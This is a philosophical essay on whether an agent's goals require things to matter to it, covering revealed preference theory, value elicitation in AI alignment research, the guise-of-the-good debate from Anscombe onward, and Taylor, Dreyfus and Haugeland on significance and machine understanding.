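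This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer an agent's goals from its choices alone. It is less serious for predictive separation, because a forecaster who makes too many distinctions in advance will predict new choices poorly. Broome's argument also doesn't show that outcomes must matter to the agent. We could describe a chess program's outcomes by asking what it would be rational for a chess player to care about, such as whether a game is won or drawn, without supposing that the program cares about that.

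### Choices or evaluations

Economists often avoid such questions by identifying preference with choice. In revealed preference theory, which Paul Samuelson began in 1938, to prefer x to y is roughly to choose x over y, or be disposed to, when both are available. Hausman thinks this view is untenable. He takes a preference to be a subjective total comparative evaluation, a mental ranking of alternatives by everything the agent regards as relevant. For example, if Jill ranks restaurants by how much she would enjoy them but also cares about price, that ranking is only partial. Her total ranking also includes her moral commitments and may rest partly on whims.

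Hausman borrows an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala. Vincent goes to Pizza Bella Napoli because he prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio. Tony goes there too, but only because he wrongly believes that Pizza Vesuvio is closed. Their choices look the same though their preferences are opposite, so we can't infer their preferences from their choices without knowing what each man believes. Hausman also thinks that people have preferences about things they never choose. A voter doesn't choose who wins an election, but to predict her vote we need to know who she wants to win. If preferences covered only the immediate objects of choice, the only explanation of why David chose x would be the trivial one that he preferred x to the alternatives.

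Thoma (2020, *In defence of revealed preference theory*) accepts part of this criticism. She agrees that a model should describe the options as the agent believes them to be, so that Tony chooses from a menu without Pizza Vesuvio. But she thinks this is all the psychology the theory needs, and that a preference can still be just an actual or hypothetical choice. Hausman replies that the two men would then no longer be making the same choice, and nobody could tell by watching them what they were choosing. He also argues that a hypothetical choice is a disposition to choose if one believed certain options to be available, and that such a disposition is already a mental preference.

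Thoma also has a positive argument for her view, based on how finely we describe outcomes. In everyday life we explain what people do by simple desires, such as a desire for coffee. But she drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she wants to stay calm for an important meeting. To keep her preferences consistent, a decision theorist has to describe the outcomes in much more detail, such as drinking coffee in the morning, on a day when she isn't running late, with enough left for her flatmate. Thoma doubts that people have attitudes to outcomes this detailed. If preferences are only choices, we don't have to assume they do. We can treat the causes of choice as a black box and use the same model for deliberation, habit and impulse, or for rats and pigeons.

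Hausman thinks this demands too much detail of mental preferences. They only need to distinguish the outcomes that matter for the case at hand, and the model is an idealisation. He adds that observed choices are no more detailed. After watching Thoma drink coffee on every calm day for a month, a decision theorist would still be surprised when she had tea because of a sore throat. This seems right, and as with the apple, the point is that a list of past choices doesn't tell us which features of a new situation will matter.

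In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2020) answers two objections to revealed preferences, that a choice cannot explain itself and that a good theory should identify causes. She argues that revealed preferences can explain by unifying, that is, by bringing many different choices under one pattern. Beck (2024) rejects the recent defences, including Thoma's, in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*. Erik Angner argues against Hausman in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) that economists don't need an explicit definition of preference. He also takes Hausman to imply that people form their preferences through an enormous amount of weighing and combining. Hausman answers that nobody could do this, which is why complete and transitive preferences are an idealisation.

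Neither side gives much support to explanatory separation. Thoma treats preferences as choices but doesn't think they explain choices in the everyday sense. She thinks that kind of explanation requires us to work out, from the pattern of choices, the simpler desires behind it. Preferences in Hausman's sense help cause choices, but a total ranking doesn't show which considerations went into it or why they counted. He also concedes to Guala that we can ascribe preferences of a less mental kind to committees, other animals and robots, and that his own account covers only people. A robot could have preferences in Guala's sense even if nothing mattered to it.

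### Preferences and values in AI alignment

This dispute continues in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues criticise what they call the preferentist approach, which treats preferences as an adequate representation of what people value. One popular training method follows this approach closely. People compare pairs of answers from a language model, a second model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

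These methods allow for mistakes. The most common assumption is Boltzmann rationality, on which the probability of a choice *c* is proportional to

exp(*β* E[*U*(*c*)]),

where E[*U*(*c*)] is its expected utility and *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If two answers differ in utility by 1 and *β* is 1, she picks the better answer about 73% of the time. If *β* is 0 she picks at random. It may seem that her errors now reveal how much she cares, which choices between gambles did not. But the prediction depends only on *β* multiplied by *U*. If she picks the better answer more often than her colleague does, she may care more about the difference or may simply be reading more carefully.

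Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a more basic complaint, which is that preference is a "thin" concept. It tells us that a person puts one option above another, but not whether she likes it more, judges it better or is merely disposed to pick it. It also doesn't tell us why. Without the why, they argue, we are unlikely to predict her preferences about new options in ways that she would endorse. And if we place no limits on the utility function, the emptiness that worried Broome returns. Someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges may like apples more, but a function that gives a utility of 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases fits just as well. (The rewards that researchers infer from behaviour have the same problem.)

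They also reject the completeness condition. Suppose someone must choose between staying in a democratic country, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to rank them, which is different from finding them equally good. If she found them equally good, a slightly higher salary abroad should settle the matter, and it may well not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people have such incomplete preferences, and conclude that a utility function is at best an approximation.

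Their alternative is a model of choice with three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately by each of her values, then weighs these judgements against each other as far as she can, in a way that may depend on the context, and finally decides. In Sen's example, the guest would judge an apple by how nice it is to eat and by whether it is polite to take it. These judgements agree when there are two apples in the basket, but when there is only one they conflict, and he gives politeness more weight. This explains why his choices differ even though his values are the same in both cases.

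We might get the same result from an ordinary utility function with "tasty" and "rude" as two features of the outcome. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see some merit in this proposal, but it assumes that we can always trade one value off against another. They also point out that a concept such as helpfulness is hard to treat as a feature of an option, because to apply it we have to work out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action would further it. The paper describes itself as a critical review with a research agenda. It claims that reasons have an advantage over rankings, but whether the three-stage model predicts people's choices better still needs to be tested.

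### Asking people what they attend to

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried to collect values directly. They start from the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that values are criteria for choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone looking for a restaurant to catch up with a dear friend in may check whether it is open and whether it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion is part of a value, because only it reflects something she cherishes.

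They recruited 500 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each picked one of three questions that a user might put to a chatbot. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old wouldn't do his homework, and someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January had used. GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, then interviewed the participants about what a chatbot should consider in its answer. If someone replied with a slogan, GPT-4 could ask what good the slogan was meant to protect, when the participant had lived by it, or what a person they admired would pay attention to.

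The result was a "values card", a short list of things the participant attends to when making such a choice. The cards distinguish values that share a name. One person who values honesty may look for the limits of her own evidence, another for ways her words might mislead, and a third for a feeling that she means what she is saying. On abortion, some participants wanted the chatbot to help the girl reach her own decision without pushing any other agenda. Others wanted it to help her find people in her life with more experience and wisdom. A ranking of possible answers would show that these participants disagreed, but not what either group was looking for, or that one answer might satisfy both.

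Participants then compared values by reading three stories, written by GPT-4, about a fictional person who moved from one value to another, and saying whether the person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues count a value as wiser if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one in that context, perhaps because it clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it with something else. When a majority agreed that the person had become wiser, the pair of values went into a "moral graph", a network of values with arrows pointing to the wiser ones. Unlike a preference ranking, the graph records the context in which a value applies and which values people think they would move towards as they learn.

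The process typically took 15 minutes, and 97% of participants arrived at a card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their value ended up in a fair position. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran a rival method, in which people vote on each other's statements of principle, with equivalent samples. Their own method scored higher on every relevant question they asked.

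They also wanted to know whether the graph could pick out expertise without anyone deciding in advance who the experts were. They looked at 60 conversations in which participants said that they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value among them, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22%. As more people took part, this value rose towards the top of the ranking that followed chains of arrows through the graph, but slipped slightly in the ranking that used direct votes. This is encouraging, though it concerns one value in one scenario. Following chains also assumes that if B is wiser than A, and C than B, then C is wiser than A. Klingefjord and colleagues say that this transitivity seems to hold for at least one step but needs more research.

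When participants saw values from other scenarios, they picked them as wise for their own scenario 38.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% for values from the same scenario. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values generalise. It could also mean that the cards are vague enough to suit almost any question, which is the fault the researchers find in written lists of principles. Participants were also shown the values closest in theme to their own, which would have made values from other scenarios look more relevant.

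The largest worry is that GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change of values look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues admit that a convincing story might sway people. One could check this by writing equally persuasive stories in which the person's values change in the opposite direction, and seeing how many readers still say she became wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues also warn that the process may not work outside the United States, that some conflicts are about power and have no value that balances both sides, and that the best values for a human adviser may not be the best for a chatbot. They had not yet trained a model on the graph, so they couldn't say whether people would prefer its answers.

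Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and others from both groups later co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025). They argue that AI systems need "thick models of value", which would help distinguish a lasting value from a passing preference, and that institutions should also be aligned with what people value.

The interviews select criteria by significance, so a criterion goes on a card only if the participant wants to honour or cherish something by attending to it. A machine could then follow the card without cherishing anything, just as a travel agent can book a quiet hotel for a client without caring about quiet. So we may need to ask what matters to a person to find out what her goals are, even if we can then use those goals without thinking about significance. A fair test would give one group of forecasters the participants' cards and another group the participants' rankings of past answers, then compare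 how well each group predicted the participants' choices between new answers.

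## From 1957: whether an aim explains an action if nothing in it seems good

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that we don't understand a person's want until we know what she sees in the thing she wants. A ranking of her options can put one at the top without showing this. Anscombe's argument belongs to a tradition, going back to Aristotle, which holds that people see some good in whatever they want or intentionally do. Philosophers call this thesis the guise of the good. It connects goals to one kind of significance, the agent's own judgement that the outcome is good.

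### A saucer of mud

Anscombe suggests telling someone "I want a saucer of mud". The listener will probably ask what for. If the answer is that it isn't for anything, a listener who takes the request seriously will try to find out what is desirable about the mud. It might be a symbol of something, or pleasant to touch.

Anscombe calls an answer of this kind a desirability characterisation, and it ends the series of "What for?" questions. Suppose a woman wants mud to put on her face because it feels cool and pleasant there. It would make no sense to ask what she wants something pleasant for. We can still criticise her, perhaps by pointing out that the mud is filthy. Anscombe's own illustration is a Nazi who says it befits a Nazi to spend his last hour exterminating Jews. Once he has said it befits him, we can't ask what for, though we can attack his reasoning in other ways.

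Anscombe doesn't claim that people want only what is really good, or that there is just one sort of good. Someone might want a saucer of mud for its warmth, for example. She also allows that a person can see that something is good in some way without wanting it. But she does limit what can count as an answer when we ask what good the agent sees in it. Boyle and Lavin's *Goodness and Desire* (2010) quotes her requirement that the good the agent has in mind must be "one of the many forms of good", even if he is wrong to think that the thing has it. "It's a saucer of mud" would not meet this requirement.

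Knowing what the woman sees in the mud can help us predict what she will do. She may accept a jar of cold clay if she wants the mud for her skin, but not if she wants a souvenir of the river where she grew up. But, as with the cyclists, we could record her reason as a further goal, so the example doesn't count against predictive separation. Anscombe's point is about understanding, and it counts against explanatory separation. She also thinks the concept of wanting requires a person to see some good in what they want. If so, constitutive separation is false too, at least for people.

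### The man and the radios

In *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), the philosopher Warren Quinn describes a man in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he finds switched off. He doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else, and he sees nothing good in the radios being on. Quinn used the case to argue against the view that a desire, understood as a disposition of this sort, gives a person a reason to act. We can set out his argument and extend it to explanation as follows.

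1. The man is disposed to turn on every radio he sees is off, and there is nothing more to his state than this.
2. If a desire is only a disposition to bring something about, then he desires that the radios be on.
3. If desires of this kind always gave people reasons, he would have some reason to turn on each radio, at least when it cost him nothing.
4. He has no reason at all to turn them on.
5. So a bare disposition to do something doesn't give a person a reason to do it.
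6. To make a person's action intelligible, we have to show what he took to speak in favour of it.
7. The man takes nothing to speak in favour of turning on radios.
8. So his disposition doesn't make his action intelligible.

One can accept the argument up to step 5 and reject the rest, because people often act on considerations that give them no good reason to act. We understand someone who stays at home because of his horoscope, even though he has no good reason to. Step 6 allows for this, since he thinks the horoscope counts in favour of staying in, whereas the man with the radios doesn't think anything counts in favour of what he does.

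His behaviour is easy to predict. If he walks into a shop with twelve radios, three of which are playing, we can expect him to reach for the other nine. If he is like the systems in earlier theories of purpose, he will fetch a chair when a radio is on a high shelf and look for a socket when one is unplugged. The case is therefore no objection to predictive separation. Explanatory separation is harder to defend, because we know his goal and his means and still want to know why he turns radios on. A neurologist might find brain damage that causes the disposition. That would answer one question about him, in the way we explain a twitch, but a defender of explanatory separation would have to say that there is nothing else to ask.

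It is less clear what is missing in Quinn's example. The man judges nothing in his aim to be good, but he also feels no attraction to the radios and takes no pleasure in them. If he felt longing whenever he saw a silent radio, we might begin to understand him, even if he thought the longing stupid. Helm would say that the radios have no import for him, and someone who explains desire by the brain's reward system would look for a missing reward. The example therefore better supports the claim that some kind of significance is needed than the claim that it must be a judgement about what is good.

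### Desire as a disposition

The philosopher Michael Smith defends step 2. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), he distinguishes beliefs from desires by their direction of fit, meaning whether the state changes to fit the world or the world has to change to fit the state. If I believe that the radio is on and then see that it is off, my belief tends to disappear. If I instead desire that it be on, my desire tends to remain and disposes me to turn it on. This definition does not refer to feeling or evaluation.

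Smith uses the idea to argue that motivation always involves desire. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit, and to be in such a state is to desire something. So the man's desire that the radio be on and his belief that pressing the switch will turn it on would together explain why he presses it. Smith can still agree with Quinn that the man has no good reason, because he separates motivating reasons, which explain what we do, from normative reasons, which justify it, and holds that we can explain an action without justifying it.

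If this is all a desire is, constitutive separation looks easy to defend. A thermostat's setting would count as a desire, since the setting stays in place when the sensor registers cold, and it turns on the heater. Smith could object that a sensor doesn't perceive anything, but he would then have to say what perception adds.

Boyle and Lavin think the definition fails even for people. If I want to go to the shop and a powerful wind blows me there, I haven't done what I wanted to do, even though I am where I wanted to be. Similarly, a runner who wants to finish a race won't be satisfied if the stewards carry her over the line. Such people want to perform an action, so we can't say what they want without already using the idea of intentional action. This is a problem for anyone who wants to define intentional action as movement caused by desires. Smith might redescribe the runner's desire as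 a desire that her own desire cause her to run over the line. Boyle and Lavin reply to proposals like this that the description still contains an action, in this case running. They seem to be right about what the runner wants, but this is a point about the content of her goal, and it doesn't yet show that running has to seem good to her.

*Lacking, Needing, and Wanting* goes to the opposite extreme from Smith. It holds that to want something is simply to lack something one needs, and that what a thing needs depends on what it is to be a good thing of its kind. On this view, wanting is not a disposition to act at all, so the man would not want the radios on, however often he reached for the switch. The difficulty is that people seem to want plenty of things they don't need, such as a fourth biscuit.

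### Satan and the crockery

Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, complains that the agent in much philosophy of action is "a square", who does nothing intentionally unless he sees value in it. He traces this picture partly to the philosopher Donald Davidson, who discussed a cook adding sage to a stew to improve its taste. The statements "Adding sage will improve the taste" and "I improve the taste" don't imply anything about whether to add sage. Davidson therefore expressed the cook's desire as "It is desirable to improve the taste", which looks like a premise that supports the action. But if desires were judgements with this content, nobody could have one without the concept of desirability. Velleman objects that young children want things long before they have that concept, and that we teach it to them by disciplining the wants they already have.

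In a subtler version of Davidson's idea, the good lies in the attitude of wanting and not in its content. To want something is to regard it as good, just as to believe something is to regard it as true. Velleman answers that even regarding something as true doesn't always amount to judging that it is. Someone who fantasises that she has won the lottery regards this as true in her fantasy, but she isn't trying to get the facts right. A belief is a judgement because it responds to evidence and so aims at the truth. A desire would have to aim at the good in a similar way to be a judgement of value, and Velleman finds no sign that it does. He thinks desires aim only at what is attainable, since we can wish for the impossible, or hope that something has already happened, but we can't desire either.

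This would explain why desires can be perverse when beliefs can't. Nobody can believe "I am five inches taller than I really am", because its own wording makes it false. If desire aimed at the good, nobody could desire a thing for being bad, yet Satan in Milton's *Paradise Lost* resolves "Evil be thou my good". Anscombe thought we could make sense of this by asking Satan what is good about evil. He might say that goodness is slavish, and that by choosing evil he keeps his will free. Velleman finds this "a rather sappy Satan", who still loves liberty and glory and rejects the good only because it falls short of them.

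Velleman adds a case of his own, in which a profound disappointment throws him into despair and he smashes some crockery. He does it because it is worthless, and he would avoid it if it seemed good, even if only good for someone in despair. He isn't trying to feel better, since that seems as ludicrous to him as any other project. He thinks he would still be acting for a reason, because smashing things makes sense in light of his mood.

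Boyle and Lavin have two replies to cases like these. First, they look again at what the agent wants. Someone who takes revenge may see nothing good in the harm he does, but he may see something good in getting even. Second, they compare desires with perceptual appearances. An action can still look good to someone who judges that it isn't, just as a stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows it's straight. In an example they discuss from the philosopher Gary Watson, a squash player who is losing shamefully wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. He doesn't value the injury, but hitting the man might look satisfying for a moment.

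This works well for the squash player but less well for Velleman in his despair, who turns away from anything that looks good to him. Perhaps smashing crockery looks fitting to him, which is close to what Velleman means by saying it makes sense. Anscombe let the Nazi end the questions by saying what befits a Nazi, so by her standard being fitting may be a desirability characterisation too. The two sides could then agree about the man's state of mind and disagree only about whether being fitting is a way of being good. If it is, smashing crockery is not a counterexample, but the thesis rules out much less than it seemed to, because almost any mood makes some action fitting.

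Even if Velleman is right, explanatory separation doesn't follow. We understand the smashed crockery far better than the radios because we know that the man is in despair, which is a fact about how things matter to him. The example counts against treating significance as a judgement about what is good, but a critic of explanatory separation could instead treat it as feeling or care.

### His reason or a good reason

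Kieran Setiya argues against step 6. In *Explaining Action* (2003) he claims that to act on a reason, I must take it as my reason, which is different from taking it to be a good one. A man might telephone his former wife at midnight because she will be awake. He knows why he is calling and can tell us, but he may not think that her being awake counts in favour of calling at all. If Setiya is right, the man's answer explains the call, and we need not look for some way in which calling seemed good to him.

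Boyle and Lavin also start from the fact that people know why they are doing things, but they draw the opposite conclusion. Someone who mixes eggs and flour because he is baking a cake knows that this is why he is mixing them. If he didn't know it, he wouldn't be mixing them with that intention. So he can't have learned the explanation by observing himself, since it isn't true until he accepts it. He must have some other reason for accepting it, and Boyle and Lavin think this can only be a reason in favour of mixing the eggs. They also argue that such reasons must lead back to some general good for creatures like him.

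The weak point is the demand for a ground. Setiya could reply that the cook just decides to mix the eggs in order to bake a cake, and that his belief about why he is mixing them becomes true because he has decided. The man with the radios fits this description, since he can tell us, without watching himself, that he is pressing the switch to turn the radio on. Boyle and Lavin can admit that such a man might exist, because they claim only that rational agents must *in general* see something good in what they do. They think we can describe perverse desires as desires only by contrast with a normal case. A single counterexample therefore does much less to undermine their thesis, but we also can't infer from the thesis that any particular action must have seemed good.

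### Compulsion and whim

Watson also describes a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and he says she desires this without valuing it at all. A defender of the guise of the good could suggest that silence looks attractive to her. But such an urge might come without even that appeal, and then it would be hard to distinguish from the disposition to turn on radios. If she acted on it, we would look for a cause, such as an illness, before we looked for her reasons.

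Many compulsions are easier to understand. Someone who washes her hands forty times a day may do it to relieve a feeling of dread, and we can understand what is good about relief even if she thinks the dread absurd. She might wash less often if something else relieved the dread, whereas nothing we know about Quinn's man suggests a substitute for turning on radios. The comparison supports Anscombe on the question of understanding.

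Whims seem a stronger objection to Anscombe's view, since people often do things for no particular reason. *Reasons, Desire and Intentional Actions* mentions that we plausibly do some things intentionally but not for a reason. Anscombe accepts this and allows "for no particular reason" as an answer to "Why are you doing that?", but she denies that it always makes sense. If someone hunted out all the green books in his house, spread them carefully on the roof and gave that answer, we wouldn't understand him. She also argues that if nobody ever gave any other answer, there would be no such thing as intentional action.

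This suggests correcting step 6 to say that an isolated action can make sense without any apparent good, while a lasting goal that takes time and effort usually can't. If Quinn's man had turned on a single radio for no particular reason, we would hardly have noticed. He is baffling because he does it every time and would presumably cross a room to do it. Velleman describes playfulness as partly a tendency to want things that one sees as having no particular value. This seems true of someone who taps each railing as he walks past, even though a defender of the guise of the good might say that whims seem good because they are mildly amusing.

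### Animals, plants and torpedoes

A mouse that runs towards some fat doesn't judge that the fat is good. Neither does a cat that stalks a bird judge that the bird is good, yet Anscombe was willing to speak of intention in animals. She took "intentional" to refer to a form of description of events, and we can describe the cat as crouching in order to catch the bird. If a defender of the guise of the good restricted the thesis to people, Boyle and Lavin point out, it would be puzzling why goodness should help explain human actions but not the actions of other animals.

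They answer that it plays a part in both. They begin by testing whether an activity is goal-directed, and it is if we can explain a smaller thing a subject is doing by a larger thing it is also doing. A cat is crouching because it is stalking a bird, and a plant is budding because it is growing a new leaf, but rain doesn't fall because it is watering the plants. For such explanations to apply to a subject, they say, it must belong to a kind of thing whose powers keep one another going. For example, eating allows an animal's injuries to heal, and healing allows it to look for food again. These powers have ends, and an individual does well or badly as a thing of its kind according to whether it achieves them.

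On this view, everything that has goals also has a good, though living things relate to their good in different ways. A plant's nature directs it towards water and light. A cat can perceive things that are good for it without perceiving *that* they are good. A person can ask what is good about a thing and act on the answer. Acting under the guise of the good would then be the human form of something that all living things share.

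If this argument succeeds, and if things matter to a system whenever they can go well or badly for it, then constitutive separation fails. The torpedo is a difficult case. "It is turning right because it is chasing the ship" has the same form as the sentence about the cat. Boyle and Lavin exclude a tumble dryer that shakes because it is running its spin cycle, since shaking isn't a means to finishing the cycle. But turning right is a means to reaching the ship. To exclude the torpedo, they have to rely on their further requirement that a thing's powers sustain one another, which Rosenblueth and Wiener would see no reason to accept. Boyle and Lavin admit that their proposals are disputable at many points.

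Something may also serve the good of an individual's kind without mattering to the individual. Boyle and Lavin count reproduction among the ways a kind maintains itself. By their standard, a Pacific salmon that swims upstream, spawns and dies has done well, but we might still wonder whether any of this mattered to the salmon.

In *Aiming at the good* (2015), the philosopher Amir Saemi looks for a version of the guise of the good that applies to animals and allows that people can do what they know to be bad. He proposes that we understand desires and similar attitudes by their aims. A dog's belief that there is food in its bowl can aim at the truth even though the dog has no concept of truth, so perhaps its desire for the food can aim at the good even though the dog has no concept of goodness.

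This avoids Velleman's objection about young children, but not his claim that desires aim only at what is attainable. Dogs want chocolate even though it can poison them. Saemi could say that the dog's desire has missed its aim, as a false belief misses the truth, while Velleman could say that the desire never had that aim. To decide between them, we would need to know whether the dog's desires change when it has a chance to learn that something is bad for it.

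## From 1964: agents as beings to whom things matter

Anyone who says that a dog aims at the good still has to explain how the dog differs from a homing torpedo. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor tried to do this in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964) by asking what kind of law an animal's behaviour follows. He was attacking behaviourism, which tried to explain what animals and people do by laws connecting stimuli with movements. About twenty years later he gave a different answer: things matter to animals and people but not to machines.

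### Behaviour that a goal requires

Suppose a mouse learns to find food in the eastern arm of a maze. It always starts from the south and turns right at a crossroads. An experimenter then starts it from the north. If the mouse has only learned to turn right, it will go west and find nothing. If it turns left, it will reach the food by a movement that has never brought it food. Taylor would say that the left turn occurs because reaching the food requires it. In his sense, we explain behaviour teleologically when we say it occurs because the situation is one in which a goal requires it.

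Anyone can look at the maze and check whether the mouse must turn left to reach the food, so such an explanation doesn't appeal to a hidden purpose inside the mouse. Taylor concluded that whether animals follow laws of this form is an empirical question, and he thought the behaviourists' own experiments with rats suggested that animals do.

A torpedo seems to follow such a law too, because it turns right when reaching the ship requires it. Taylor answered that we can derive the torpedo's law from the laws of its wiring, which contain no reference to a goal. He held that a thing is really purposive only if the most basic laws of its behaviour are teleological. This claim was risky, because neuroscientists might one day derive the mouse's left turn from its neurons, and on his view the mouse would then have no more purpose than the torpedo.

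The physiologist Denis Noble objected in 1967 that whenever a goal requires a movement, the animal and its surroundings are also in some state that we can describe without mentioning the goal. That state could figure in an ordinary causal law. Taylor could reply that we might need a separate ordinary law for each layout of the maze, whereas knowing the goal lets us predict what the mouse will do in a layout nobody has tried. This is a good reason to keep talking about goals. But it applies equally to the torpedo, and it doesn't require that the food matter to the mouse, so Taylor's early argument fits predictive separation well.

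### Significance and strong evaluation

In "The Concept of a Person" (1985), Taylor no longer relied on basic laws. He proposed that agents are beings for whom things have significance, and rejected the idea that they differ from other things in their power to represent the world and plan. Under that idea, whether a machine was an agent would depend on its performance. An office computer calculates wages only relative to the people who use it, so its goals are derived. A cat's goals are original, because it needs food whatever use anyone makes of it. Taylor thought a being has original goals only if things matter to it.

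If Taylor is right, constitutive separation is false. But one might doubt that an agent's having a goal always goes together with something mattering to it. Suppose lightning struck a scrapyard and happened to assemble a working torpedo. It would chase ships although nobody had assigned it a target, and catching them would presumably not matter to it. Taylor would have to say that it has no goal at all.

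Taylor thought that people also differ from other animals in what matters to them, not just in how well they pursue it. Pride, shame and dignity depend on what he called strong evaluation, which means judging one's desires as worthy or unworthy by a standard that doesn't depend on how strong those desires are. Choosing pie over soup for lunch is usually weak evaluation, because feeling like pie is reason enough. Someone who finds her sister's diary may badly want to read it and still think that prying is contemptible. If she stopped minding, that wouldn't make prying acceptable, and her present self would say that she had become worse.

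Abbey's introduction to Taylor's work, *Timely Meditations in an Untimely Mode*, explains that Taylor takes strong evaluations to be part of how normally functioning adults understand themselves, even if they never put them into words. A utility function that ranks leaving a diary closed above reading it would predict that a person leaves it closed, but it would also put her contempt for prying on the same scale as her liking for pies. Taylor would regard that as a poor explanation.

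Taylor raises a harder problem for predictive separation when he argues that people's descriptions of themselves help to make them who they are. Suppose a woman criticises a colleague's work and thinks she is defending standards. She then realises that "envy" is a better word for what she feels, and she stops. A forecaster who fixed her goals in advance would miss this change unless he could also predict how she would come to describe them. Abbey reports that Taylor insists social scientists must take such self-interpretations into account when they explain behaviour. This problem arises for people, though not for the mouse.

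### Why relevance might depend on concerns

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from the 1960s that significance has a practical function, because our concerns determine which facts are relevant. He was criticizing attempts to build intelligence from facts and rules, an approach his former student John Haugeland later named "good old-fashioned AI". Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, recalls that this approach worked in tiny artificial worlds, such as one in which a program moved simulated blocks on command. It ran into trouble with children's stories because the programs lacked a four-year-old's common sense.

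In the interview *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Pagondiotis and Haugeland discuss an example that Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave in 1960. A program has to translate "The box was in the pen" into a language with different words for a play pen and a fountain pen. A fact about the sizes of boxes and pens could settle which word to use, but the program first has to find that fact among all the others it has stored. And if the previous sentence says that nobody ever found the microfilm, the box may be tiny and the pen may be a fountain pen after all. Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, had hoped that about ten million facts would be enough for common sense. But ten million facts make roughly 50 trillion pairs, and sometimes the program will need to use three facts together.

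People don't seem to search like this. A thirsty person who walks into a kitchen notices a glass, while someone who has just dropped a ring there notices the gaps between the floorboards. Dreyfus, who drew on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, thought our sense of relevance depends on being involved in some activity. He also thought that common sense is largely know-how, and it seemed hopeless to him to try to give it to a computer, because that would require writing down all the interests, feelings, motivations and bodily capacities that make up a human being.

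Dreyfus's kitchen example is not enough to establish his claim. The thirsty person notices the glass because she wants a drink, but an engineer could give a program the goal of finding a glass. Dreyfus also has to show that a goal would not guide what a system notices unless the system cared about that goal.

Critics complained that Dreyfus had only described how intelligence feels, and that nobody had proposed any mechanism for it except symbols and rules. He and his brother Stuart later found a better candidate in neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of their connections in response to examples and apply what they learn to new cases. This supported his claim that relevance doesn't come from rules. But a network can learn from examples without having any concerns, which threatened his other claim, that relevance depends on concerns. Dreyfus saw the problem and argued that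 a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs, desires and emotions and had a body like theirs.

### A rat and a pair of jeans

Haugeland applied the idea to reading in "Understanding Natural Language" (1979). *Haugeland's understanding* (Lemelin, 2025), which reinterprets the essay, quotes its best-known line, "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn".

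The essay describes four kinds of holism, or ways in which understanding depends on a larger whole. The first concerns interpretation. To decide whether a queen's move makes sense, we have to know the moves that came before it. The second concerns common sense, which we need to understand "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet". The third concerns the whole situation. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes on the essay, retells the story of Khoja, who sees the moon in a well, tries to hook it out, and falls on his back when the hook comes loose. He then sees the moon in the sky and is proud of having put it back. To follow the story, a reader has to keep track of both what happened and what Khoja thinks happened.

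The fourth, existential holism, concerns the reader. A friend of Haugeland's kept a white rat that followed her around the campus. One day a dog frightened it, and it ran so far up her trouser leg that any movement might have crushed it. She "very sheepishly" let down her jeans and pulled it out, and the passers-by applauded.

German has several words for "sheepish", some closer to "simple" or "stupid" and one closer to "bashful". To choose correctly, a translator has to see that the woman could save the rat only by undressing in public, and that this embarrassed her. Haugeland thinks that to appreciate her embarrassment, a being must have a sense of itself that matters to it and that an awkward incident can damage. So a computer without such a sense could not reliably translate the story.

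The first part of this seems right, since a reader who missed the embarrassment would miss the joke. The next step is weaker, because an anthropologist can learn that showing the soles of one's feet is shameful in some country, and translate a story about it correctly, even if she has never minded showing her own. Haugeland could answer that she is drawing on her shame about other things. To test his claim, we would need a translator that had never been ashamed of anything.

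### Understanding shame without having any

In his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*, Haugeland called the missing ingredient "ego involvement". Edelman (1990), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?*, replies that his argument fails for two reasons. First, Haugeland hasn't shown that one must simulate the processes behind ego involvement to understand it. We don't usually think that a doctor must reproduce an illness in herself to understand it. Second, even if a system did have to simulate ego involvement, it could do so without having any, just as an actor can simulate shame without feeling it.

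Haugeland might say that the actor gets it right because he remembers real shame. But this is a claim about how people learn to simulate shame, and it doesn't follow that there is no other way. Edelman's second objection seems stronger to me, because it applies even if understanding other people always involves some kind of imitation.

In *Review of John Haugeland's Artificial Intelligence* (1987), the computer scientist John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, calls the book excellent but says that it mistakes AI for a branch of biology. He sees AI as a branch of computer science that studies how a machine should decide what to do to achieve goals when its information and computing power are limited. He compares it with linear programming, a technique for finding the largest or smallest value of a quantity under constraints. In draft notes for the review, he adds that simulating another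 system is often neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding it. We can know that a man will try to achieve his goals without reproducing what goes on in him.

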